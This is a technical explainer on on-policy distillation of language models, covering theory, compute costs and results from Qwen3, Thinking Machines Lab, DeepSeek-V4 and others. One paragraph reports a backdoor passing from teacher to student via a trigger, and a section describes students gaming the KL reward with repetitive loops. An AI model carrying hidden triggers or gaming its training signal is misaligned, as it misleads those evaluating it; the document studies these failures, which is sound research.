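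In a separate test with a smaller teacher, the results improved further when the reference model was not the student but the teacher before its reinforcement learning. The log-ratio then measures what reinforcement learning changed in the teacher, whereas with the student as reference it also includes other differences between a large model and a small one.

### Where the analogy with RLHF breaks down

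The derivation is exact for whole answers, but GKD is not RLHF with a different reward model, because its second phase uses no human preferences. The student learns about what people want only if human judgements shaped the teacher, in which case it also inherits any mistakes in those judgements.

The teacher's feedback is also much denser. It gives a full distribution at each position, while InstructGPT's reward model gives one number for a whole answer. However, GKD's update does not account for how a token affects the text that follows. Yang and colleagues note that recent implementations do the same, which amounts to reinforcement learning that counts only the immediate reward. Developers therefore run an update closer to supervised learning, even though the objective they write down is that of RLHF.

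The most important difference from RLHF is that distillation has a known target, because the best policy is the teacher. Developers can sample as many answers from the teacher as their budget allows. SFT on those answers aims at the same target, so the student doesn't have to write anything itself. In RLHF, developers can't sample from the best policy directly, so the case for on-policy text is stronger there than in distillation.

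### Does the student need to write the text?

DAgger's bound suggests that it does, since a student that only copies could make errors that grow with the square of the answer's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this conclusion depends on how the student's errors are measured. The classic analysis counts how often the student picks the wrong action at a single step. Foster and colleagues analyse the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, and measure the error over whole answers.

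Their argument is easiest to follow with an expert that always has exactly one action for each state. Until the student first departs from the expert, the two have been in the same states. The chance that the student departs at some point is therefore the same whether one checks it on the expert's text or on the student's own, and an answer without a departure earns the full reward. Low error on demonstrations thus carries over to the student's own text. With $n$ demonstrations, a total reward between 0 and $R$, and a set $\Pi$ of possible students that includes the expert, the student falls short of the expert by at most

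$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The length of the answer doesn't appear. Take a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, a million possible students, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$. The shortfall is then at most 1.4 percentage points, whether an answer has a hundred tokens or ten thousand. (A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so the number is only an illustration.)

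The result requires a student that uses the same weights at every position, as language models do, so that each long demonstration provides many examples for training those weights. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the student, no interactive method can improve on this in general, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. If the expert chooses at random among several actions, as a language model does, the bound shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added, but it still doesn't grow with length if the total reward is limited. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make imitation worse. Results for text generation were mostly similar but less clear-cut.

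The assumption that the set of possible students includes the expert is weak for distillation. A T5 with 77 million parameters can't reproduce one with 3 billion, and trying to imitate it may bring the compounding errors back. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that such a mismatch could give interaction an advantage that their main results don't capture.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, ask how close a learner can come to the best available student when no possible student equals the teacher. Their first result counts against the usual on-policy methods. The example has two possible students and a situation that the teacher almost never gets into. The poor student gets into it in about half of its answers but then behaves just like the teacher. The good student almost never gets into it but would behave very badly there. If the poor student writes the training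 text, the situation comes up so often that the good student looks worse on that text, and a method that picks whichever student fits the text best will keep the poor one. In this construction, that happens with probability at least one quarter for a broad class of losses that includes both directions of KL.

The fix gives less weight to a position if the student being evaluated would rarely have written the text before it. With this correction and a cap on the loss from any one answer, on-policy learning achieves the best possible guarantee in the setting studied.

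Training on text written by the teacher can give the same guarantee, again with a cap on each answer's loss. So in principle, even a student that can't match its teacher doesn't need to write its own training text. This agrees with experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, in which on-policy text had no general advantage.

How much information the teacher gives about each token can matter more than whether the teacher or the student writes the text. To save computation, some on-policy methods use only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. The student can learn from a low probability that its token was a poor choice, but not which token would have been better. In the worst case, this multiplies the number of answers needed by a factor that can be as large as the vocabulary. Training on text written by the teacher avoids this problem because the tokens show what the teacher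 would choose. GKD also avoids it by using the teacher's full distribution over possible tokens.

These are worst-case results. The usual methods fail on an artificial task with two steps and two possible students, whereas real training adjusts millions of weights gradually and could correct the poor student's habit directly. The repaired algorithm has to evaluate every possible student after each answer, which is impossible for a neural network, and Liu, Wei and Zimmert leave practical versions and tests to future work. They also cite research from 2026 in which interaction helps. In one case, it brings an exponential advantage when the expert's feedback is noisy and the student is judged against a noise-free expert. A language model that sometimes makes mistakes may be closer to that noisy expert than to the flawless one in the older theory.

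## Qwen3 and Thinking Machines: the cost and the failures of on-policy distillation

GKD's largest student had 800 million parameters. The Chinese company Alibaba later used on-policy distillation to train most of the models in its open Qwen3 family. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that, from the same starting point, distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time.

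The largest Qwen3 models went through SFT on long worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, more SFT and a final round of reinforcement learning on over 20 kinds of task. Like DeepSeek-R1, they went through both phases twice. Alibaba did not want to repeat all this for six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, so it distilled them in two phases:

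1. Larger models wrote answers, some with a chain of thought and some without, and the smaller models learned from them by SFT.
2. Each smaller model wrote its own answers. Training then moved its token probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B by minimising the KL divergence.

To see what the second phase was worth, Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first and trained it further in two ways, using only mathematics and programming problems:

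| Test (%) | After first phase | Then reinforcement learning | Then on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours for this step | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

The 1,800 hours almost certainly don't include training the teacher, since reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter model alone took ten times as many. The saving therefore applies to developers who already have a strong model and want smaller ones.

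Alibaba also concluded that distillation let the student solve a wider range of problems. Distillation raised pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both scores unchanged. But each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each rise amounts to one more problem solved.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found no such extension. They sampled 256 answers per problem from a student before and after distillation. For problems that only the distilled student had solved, they drew 768 more answers from the original student and checked the solutions by hand. After this, no problem remained that only the distilled student could solve. The extra attempts favoured the original student. Both teachers were also versions of that student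 after reinforcement learning, and a much larger teacher may have more to add.

### Thinking Machines' replication

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes a replication on public models. The American company turned an ordinary reinforcement learning program into a distillation program in four steps:

1. Load the teacher so that it returns probabilities. Its weights stay fixed.
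2. Sample answers from the student and store the log-probability of each token.
3. Have the teacher compute the log-probabilities of the same tokens, which takes a single pass over the text.
4. Use the difference as each token's advantage and run the usual policy update.

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −3.91. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.18. RLHF code with a KL penalty already computes this log-probability difference for the reference model, so switching to on-policy distillation can take a single line of code that replaces the reference model with the teacher.

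As in GKD, the update ignores a token's effect on later text. Thinking Machines Lab tried taking later tokens into account and saw no improvement. Unlike in GKD, the update uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. In theory this can make learning far slower, but *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that it worked about as well as comparing the teacher and student on the student's 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens.

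The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 problems with answers from another Qwen reasoning model. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The teacher in this run was Alibaba's finished Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, although the cost estimates are based on the larger teacher.

### How to count the saving

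Thinking Machines Lab estimates that on-policy distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute than more SFT. The company did not run the additional SFT, but extrapolated the trend from the first 400,000 problems and estimated that SFT would reach 70% at about 2 million. The compute figures below are in units of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations.

| What the count includes | More SFT | On-policy distillation | Saving |
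|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student, with the teacher's SFT answers already available | 15 | 1.66 | 9 times |
| The same, plus the cost of writing those answers | 49 | 1.66 | 30 times |

A figure of 18, measured in GPU hours instead of operations, falls between these estimates. Scoring finished text runs in parallel, so it takes less time than its number of operations suggests. Leaving out the teacher's scoring gives the same ratio, 15 to 0.82. Timings in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also suggest that scoring adds little time. A training step took 868 seconds with one fixed model doing the scoring and 1,043 seconds with three, because the student's sampling takes up most of the time. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) trains on only the opening part of each answer to reduce the sampling.

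The saving also applies only to the step from 60% to 70%. The table's SFT compute is four times that of the first 400,000 problems, so it appears to cover only the additional 1.6 million. Counting the first phase's compute for both methods lowers the saving from 9 times to about 3.5, and from 30 times to about 4.4. The first phase accounts for most of the distilled model's total compute.

Thinking Machines Lab compared distillation directly with reinforcement learning by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilling the result back into the original model. The student reached its teacher's level in fewer than ten steps, and the company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computation. One reason is that the teacher gives denser feedback. Another is that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy.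 That search is still needed once to train the teacher, but the student only has to copy the strategy it found.

### Restoring a lost skill

Thinking Machines Lab tried to make a model that knew a company's internal documents and still followed instructions well. It started with Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions, and trained it on the documents, either alone or mixed with 30% chat data that Qwen3-8B had written. It then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the newly trained model, using general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

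| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

No mixture of documents and chat data preserved the model's original instruction-following score. Distillation restored nearly all of it, and the score on company questions also rose. Since the teacher is a saved copy of the model, a developer could alternate between teaching new facts and restoring old behaviour.

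An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests a limit to this. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics and distilled it on mathematics prompts, with its own earlier version as the teacher. The model lost all the gains from reinforcement learning. Distillation makes the student more like the old model on whatever prompts are used. The company's knowledge therefore probably survived because the chat prompts didn't involve it.

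### Why a model's own samples can make it worse

Thinking Machines Lab tested a simpler way to preserve a model's behaviour by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers to many prompts. The model's score for following instructions fell at every practical learning rate.

This is surprising, because the average update should be zero. For samples from the current model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0,$$

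which is also why subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected direction of a policy gradient. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that the trouble comes from finite batches. If a model opens half its answers with a greeting, a batch of ten may happen to contain six greetings, and SFT then pushes the rate up. After that update, the stored answers come from a slightly different model, so they are off-policy, and nothing corrects the drift.

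On-policy distillation avoids both problems. When the student equals the teacher, the advantage $A_t$ is exactly zero for every token, not just on average. If the student drifts, training moves it back toward the fixed teacher. The company did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the experiments in *RL's Razor*, where training on a model's own correct answers preserved its old skills as long as the model kept generating new answers.

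### Is the reward "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable", unlike most reward models, in the sense that a low value always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. That behaviour can still be wrong if the teacher is wrong.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) works this out for models that predict a number. If the true value is $t_0$, the teacher's prediction $t$ and the student's $s$, the student's real error is

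$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}(t_0-s)^2=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}(t-s)^2+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}(t_0-t)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-t)(t-s)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the imitation error, which training lowers. When the student copies the teacher perfectly, the first and last terms are zero and only the teacher's own error remains. The student's real error can rise during training. For example, if the truth is 10, the teacher predicts 12 and the student predicts 11, the student's real error is 0.5, and learning to copy the teacher perfectly raises it to 2.

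*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as a student model getting closer to its teacher but further from the truth. To measure it, Tiapkin and colleagues used one language model, the oracle, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained a teacher on the oracle's answers and a student on the teacher's, and tracked the student's distance from the teacher and the oracle. The design resembles Gao and colleagues' use of a "gold" reward model.

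Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. It did not occur when either the teacher or the student kept generating new answers. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of the data, and more varied prompts or a larger fixed set also reduced it. The result supports training on newly generated answers, but not on-policy ones in particular, since new answers from the teacher worked too.

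A student can also copy faults that ordinary tests don't reveal. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the teacher a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The student learned the backdoor while becoming better at refusing ordinary harmful requests. The attack also needed training prompts that contained the trigger, so the experiment is not evidence that such behaviour arises by accident.

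### Loops that earn a good score

The more common failure in 2026 came from the student. The teacher's predictions depend on text the student writes, so the student can create contexts in which the teacher assigns high probability to almost any token the student produces next.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, found student models that repeated one sentence over and over. In one answer, the line "You are a helpful assistant" recurred until the student and teacher always ranked the same next token first, and the median KL divergence between them fell to 0.0004. The share of answers with such loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training. When the teacher continued a student's loop by choosing its own most probable token at each step, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases.

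A hypothetical example shows how a loop can lower a student's total divergence from the teacher. Suppose the student's normal reasoning adds an average of 0.05 per token over 2,000 tokens, for a total of 100. If starting a loop adds 10 and each of the next 8,000 tokens adds 0.0004, the total is about 13. By this measure the loop is much closer to the teacher, even though the answer is worthless.

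Cui and colleagues show that the teacher can favor such text before distillation begins. They had Qwen3-4B score answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, and ranked the answers by average advantage. The highest-scoring tenth contained more overlong and repetitive answers than the rest, and almost none were correct. After distillation, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. For the teacher's own answers, the figures were 2.1% and zero. The training loss still converged as smoothly as in a successful run.

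Thinking Machines Lab's claim is still literally true, because the teacher does assign high probability to each token in the loop. But a student can earn a good score with a bad answer, so the reward is hackable in the sense that matters for RLHF. Gu and colleagues already had to suppress repeated phrases in MiniLLM in 2023. A teacher that writes well may also give unreliable scores to text it would never write itself.

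### When a stronger teacher fails

Li and colleagues trained the same student, R1-Distill-1.5B, with each of two teachers. The student was one of the small Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's data. One teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the other was the 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's series, which was slightly better at mathematics. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the first teacher but did not improve at all when trained with the larger one.

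They conclude that a teacher has to offer something the student hasn't already seen in training. The two DeepSeek models had learned from the same data, so the larger one's higher score may only reflect a better fit to that data. In another test, they used the larger model to teach a student that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The student got worse, even though the teacher scored higher.

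Their other condition is that the teacher and student have compatible styles of reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned more from a 4-billion-parameter base model trained with GRPO than from the finished Qwen3-4B, though the two teachers were about equally good at mathematics. The GRPO teacher's most probable next tokens overlapped more with the student's from the start of training. The overlap with the finished model caught up later, but the student it taught remained less accurate.

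A poor signal doesn't explain the failure of the 7-billion-parameter teacher. A correct answer had a 75% chance of outscoring an incorrect one under its scores, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suspected that the corrections at different tokens cancelled one another out. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, measured this with a quantity they call coherence:

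$$C=\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2}$$

Here $g$ is the change in weights that the teacher's score at one position would produce. $C$ is 1 if all the changes are the same and 0 if they come in equal and opposite pairs. Hong and colleagues found that two things separated healthy runs from stalled ones, coherence and how far the student's network adapted to the corrections. The successful teachers' strongest corrections also tended to fall where a sentence begins or the reasoning changes course, while those of the larger teachers fell more often on technical details within sentences.

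### Long answers and wrong turns

A teacher's scores also become less useful late in a long answer. Li and colleagues stopped students' answers partway and let the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 0.02 higher. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable, and the instability started at the end of the answers and spread towards the beginning. Liu and colleagues, who had noticed that teachers became less confident as the student's text grew longer, saw a similar pattern at larger scale. Performance improved up to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and declined at 39,000.

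When the teacher assigns about the same probability to every next token, its term in the advantage is nearly constant, so the advantage depends mainly on the student's own probabilities. The formula for $A_t$ then favours tokens to which the student gives low probability, which makes the student's choices more random, as Li and colleagues observed at the ends of long answers. Liu and colleagues argue the opposite, that training reinforces the student's existing habits.

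As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose looking one token ahead. Where the student is uncertain, the program tries several of the student's likely tokens and adds a reward for those after which the teacher would be most confident. Across six mathematics and programming tests, this improved a 7-billion-parameter student by an average of 2.57 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation, and by 4.92 points on AIME 2026 with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. However, repetition also makes a teacher more confident, so the extra reward could encourage loops in a student already prone to them.

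The student's mistakes are a separate problem from length. In GKD, the teacher is meant to show the student how to continue after an error, but it may continue the error instead. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that led the student to this error, but not the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from the text before it.

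Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested what happens when such text dominates training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on about 1,000 mathematics problems that it solved at most three quarters of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the KL divergence kept falling. The same program raised another student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on easier problems.

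The pattern is more convincing than the size of the effect. Much of the evidence comes from a test with only 30 problems, and three repeats of one configuration gave changes of −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The successful run also used a different student and different problems, so Yang and colleagues can't say which difference mattered. Still, a developer who wants to concentrate training on a model's failures has some reason to mix in problems it can already solve.

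### Changing what the teacher scores

If a student exploits the scores on bad answers, one remedy is to leave those answers out of training. Cui and colleagues left out every answer that reached the length limit. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers remained.

Yu and colleagues instead changed the scores, with a method called TIDE. It trains only on positions where the two models disagree strongly, and treats two cases differently:

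- The student wrote a token that the teacher considers very unlikely. The ordinary advantage has no lower limit, and the most negative 1% of tokens supplied nearly half of the total gradient. TIDE replaces $A_t$ with $2(e^{A_t/2}-1)$, which can't fall below −2. An advantage of −3.91 becomes −1.72, and one of −13.1 becomes −2.00.
- The teacher favours a token that the student almost never writes. Sampling will rarely produce it, so TIDE raises its probability directly, using the forward KL over the teacher's most probable tokens.

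When the teacher and student were badly matched, TIDE raised average accuracy from 6.9% to about 20% and shortened the average answer from 22,395 to 7,294 tokens. Training only on the best-matched 60% of positions gave an average accuracy of just 7.2%.

Yu and colleagues selected which positions to train on, while Li and colleagues selected tokens within each position and got nearly the full benefit from only those that both models ranked among their most probable. The two results seem to conflict, but two models can have the same top candidates at a position and still disagree sharply about which is best. Li and colleagues' result also came from a pair of models that were already well matched.

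Li and colleagues also improved results by using prompts from the teacher's training, or even just the same wording around each problem. This made the student's answers less varied, so they recommend mixing in other prompts.

### What the first phase contributes

Starting with SFT on the teacher's answers, as Alibaba had done, was usually the most effective remedy. When Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 answers from Qwen3-4B, the later on-policy phase was more stable and reached a higher accuracy than on-policy distillation alone. Cui and colleagues used the same fine-tuned model in their own setting. It never collapsed and averaged 16.4%, a better result than masking long answers gave.

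The other student didn't get an equal amount of extra training in either comparison, so the advantage could come just from more data. Hong and colleagues provide better evidence that the preparation matters. In their experiments with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, SFT on the teacher's text could prepare a student without noticeably raising its accuracy at first. On-policy distillation then brought large gains, but it could make the student's writing worse if the student hadn't had enough preparation.

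Thinking Machines Lab attributes the different roles of the two phases to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises forward KL, so it can make the student likely to write tokens it would otherwise almost never write. The on-policy phase minimises reverse KL and mostly shifts probability among answers the student can already produce. In RLHF, demonstrations likewise make good answers common enough for the second phase to find. In distillation, they also keep the student's text familiar enough for the teacher to evaluate.

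A student that already resembles its teacher may not need this phase. Thinking Machines Lab skipped it when distilling from a version of Qwen3-8B-Base that the lab had trained with reinforcement learning, and the student still caught up in fewer than ten steps.

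## DeepSeek-V4: several specialist models merged into one

Alibaba and Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to pass one model's skills to another, while DeepSeek used it to combine the skills of more than ten models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. For each one, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. It then trained a single student model on text that the student itself generated, with the specialists as teachers.

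The two-phase pattern therefore occurs both within each specialist's training and in the pipeline as a whole. The distillation replaces mixed reinforcement learning, a stage of DeepSeek's earlier training in which one model learned from the rewards of all areas at once.

### Training the specialists

DeepSeek trained each specialist from the pretrained model, first with SFT on examples from its area and then with GRPO using rewards for that area. It also trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, using different length penalties and context limits.

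For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek replaced the usual kind of reward model with the policy itself, which judges answers against a written rubric. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek found that this needed very few human annotations. However, a model that judges its own answers may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

### Merging them into one student

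The student minimises a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences to the $N$ specialists $\pi_{E_i}$, measured on text it has sampled itself:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

The weights $w_i$ usually reflect how important each specialist is. Taken literally, the formula asks the student to match every specialist on every prompt. If the weights add up to 1, the best policy would then be a geometric mean of the teachers:

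$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_{E_i}(y)^{w_i}$$

This would be a poor result. Suppose the mathematics specialist gives the right next step in a mathematics problem a probability of 0.9 and the coding specialist gives it 0.2. With equal weights, the right step gets √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.42 and the alternative gets √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.28. After normalisation, the student takes the right step only 60% of the time.

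DeepSeek wants the student to learn from whichever specialist is relevant to the task. Its program sorts the training samples by teacher, which suggests that each sample has only one teacher. *MOPD-Router* (2026) describes this kind of routing, where a label on the prompt determines the teacher, as the norm in multi-teacher distillation.

DeepSeek also scores the full vocabulary. Thinking Machines Lab scored only the token the student generated, which DeepSeek says makes the updates noisy and often destabilises training. Storing every teacher's probabilities for more than 100,000 tokens at each position would take far too much memory, so DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal activations and recomputes the probabilities from them during the update.

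Smaller experiments suggest that such precision isn't always needed. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, gave each token a reward of +1 if the teacher considered it more likely than the student did and −1 if less likely. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 65.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 64.1% under the ordinary reverse KL. They think the sign of the difference is enough because the student keeps returning to similar situations, and the reward changes sign once the student overshoots. Their single-teacher runs used students of up to 30 billion parameters, so DeepSeek's much larger models may still need the steadier estimate.

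### What DeepSeek reported

With maximum reasoning effort, the larger model scored 93.5% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with 88.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, it scored 80.6%, almost level with Claude's 80.8%. It was weaker on factual knowledge, scoring 57.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

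These comparisons are between finished models that differ in data, size and architecture, so they show that a pipeline ending in distillation can produce a strong model, but not how much the distillation contributed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, adds no new algorithms, and attributes essentially all its gains to better data and training environments.

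### MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5

Xiaomi had already merged specialists this way in a model with 309 billion parameters. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, then separate reinforcement learning for areas such as search, coding, mathematics and safety, then distillation into one student. Some teachers were trained with SFT alone, and in areas where the student was already the best model available, it served as its own teacher.

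Xiaomi by default adds an outcome reward to the teacher's score:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

The second term can come from GRPO. Suppose the teacher slightly favours a token, so the first term is +0.18, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The token's total is +0.68 in a correct answer with an outcome advantage of +1, and −0.32 in a wrong answer with an advantage of −1. The student can therefore learn to avoid a mistake that the teacher's term does not penalise.

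The student ended above its best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks. This selection includes the two largest shortfalls:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
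| BrowseComp, web search | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

Xiaomi's statement that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance across all domains is too strong, because on web search the student closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses distillation to repair forgetting. Z.ai trains one model in successive rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, and each round can damage what the model learned before. In the final stage, saved checkpoints from earlier stages serve as teachers, each for the prompts it was trained on. The log-ratio between the teacher's and the model's probabilities replaces the advantage computed from outcomes. This method doesn't need to compare several answers to the same prompt, so Z.ai samples one answer per prompt, compared with 32 in the reasoning stage.

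### Simpler ways to merge

If specialists share a starting model $\theta_0$, a developer can also combine their weights directly, without further training:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_{d}(\theta_d-\theta_0)$$

With three specialists, $\lambda=1/3$ gives the plain average. Task arithmetic tunes $\lambda$, so the merged model can keep more of each specialist's change.

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, used a 3-billion-parameter model to compare these methods with distillation. They trained the model on a mixture of demonstrations, used reinforcement learning to make three specialists from it, and then tried to combine the three skills in one model. The last column shows how much of the specialists' average gain each method recovered.

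| | Mathematics | Programming | Instructions | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SFT model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 0% |
| The three specialists | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 100% |
| SFT on selected samples | 23.4 | 19.2 | 36.9 | 12.6% |
| Average of the weights | 20.0 | 19.8 | 43.9 | 32.9% |
| Task arithmetic | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 71.7% |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 21.6 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 49.3% |
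| Ordinary multi-teacher distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 35.6% |
| Open-MOPD | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 83.4% |

Ordinary distillation barely beat averaging the weights and did worse than the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had replaced. It was weakest at instruction following. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total, but their answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and programming. Because the loss counts every token equally, instruction following had only 0.99% of the influence on training.

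Open-MOPD changes three things:

1. It gives each area a third of the total weight, which multiplies the loss on each instruction-following token by about 33. This raised the overall score by 1.17 points, almost entirely through better instruction following.
2. During training, it shifts weight towards areas where the student is still far from its teacher. The opposite rule, which boosted areas with small remaining gaps, made training collapse at step 74.
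3. It recalculates the student's probabilities before each update on a stored batch, so that the scores describe the current student.

Conflict between the teachers, another plausible cause, did not appear to be the main problem in Open-MOPD. The teachers' probabilities for a token differed by more than a factor of 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. Leaving out the most disputed tokens lowered the score, perhaps because those are where a specialist's expertise matters. Still, some conflicts probably do harm, because Lin and colleagues improved on ordinary routing by using all the teachers on every token. When the teachers disagree, their method follows the specialist for that area, but it gives the token no reward if the specialist strongly conflicts with the others.

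SFT probably did poorly because of how that baseline was trained. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) used Open-MOPD's data and tests and found that SFT could match on-policy distillation when the settings were well chosen and the training data was rejection-sampled. This agrees with the experiments of Piskorz and colleagues.

Developers can combine weight merging with distillation. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) tested merged weights as the student's starting point. The merged model could score lower than one prepared by SFT before distillation and still score higher afterward, so early scores were a poor guide to final ones. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model whose developers merged several SFT models to form the student, then distilled reinforcement-learning specialists into it, scoring the full vocabulary as DeepSeek does.

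### Which specialists teach best

DeepSeek trained its specialists with both SFT and reinforcement learning. *TRAIN4MERGE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers trained only with SFT to teachers trained only with reinforcement learning. All teachers and students started from the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

| Score (%) | Starting model | SFT teacher | Its student | RL teacher | Its student |
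|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a mobile phone | 17.7 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| Geometry problems | 79.7 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 91.5 |
| Locating items on a screen | 65.2 | 68.2 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 71.2 |

Students trained with reinforcement-learning teachers did better in every area than those trained with SFT teachers, even where the reinforcement-learning teachers were weaker. A single student trained with three teachers of the same kind averaged 60.0% with reinforcement-learning teachers and 59.0% with SFT teachers.

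Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights less than SFT does, which leaves the teacher closer to the student and easier to follow. That fits the results of *RL's Razor*. It may also help explain Xiaomi's disappointing web search result, since that teacher came from SFT. But the differences Huang and colleagues found are small. The largest, on phone tasks, is 85 successes against 70 in 351 attempts, and they picked each student's best checkpoint by its score on the same tests.

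### Skills outside the training data

A merged model can match its teachers on familiar tests and still lose ability elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (November 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained specialists from Qwen3-8B on different sets of mathematics problems, then distilled them back into the original model. Across their mathematics experiments, the merged models reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on familiar tests, but scored 2% to 16% below the original model on harder or less familiar ones.

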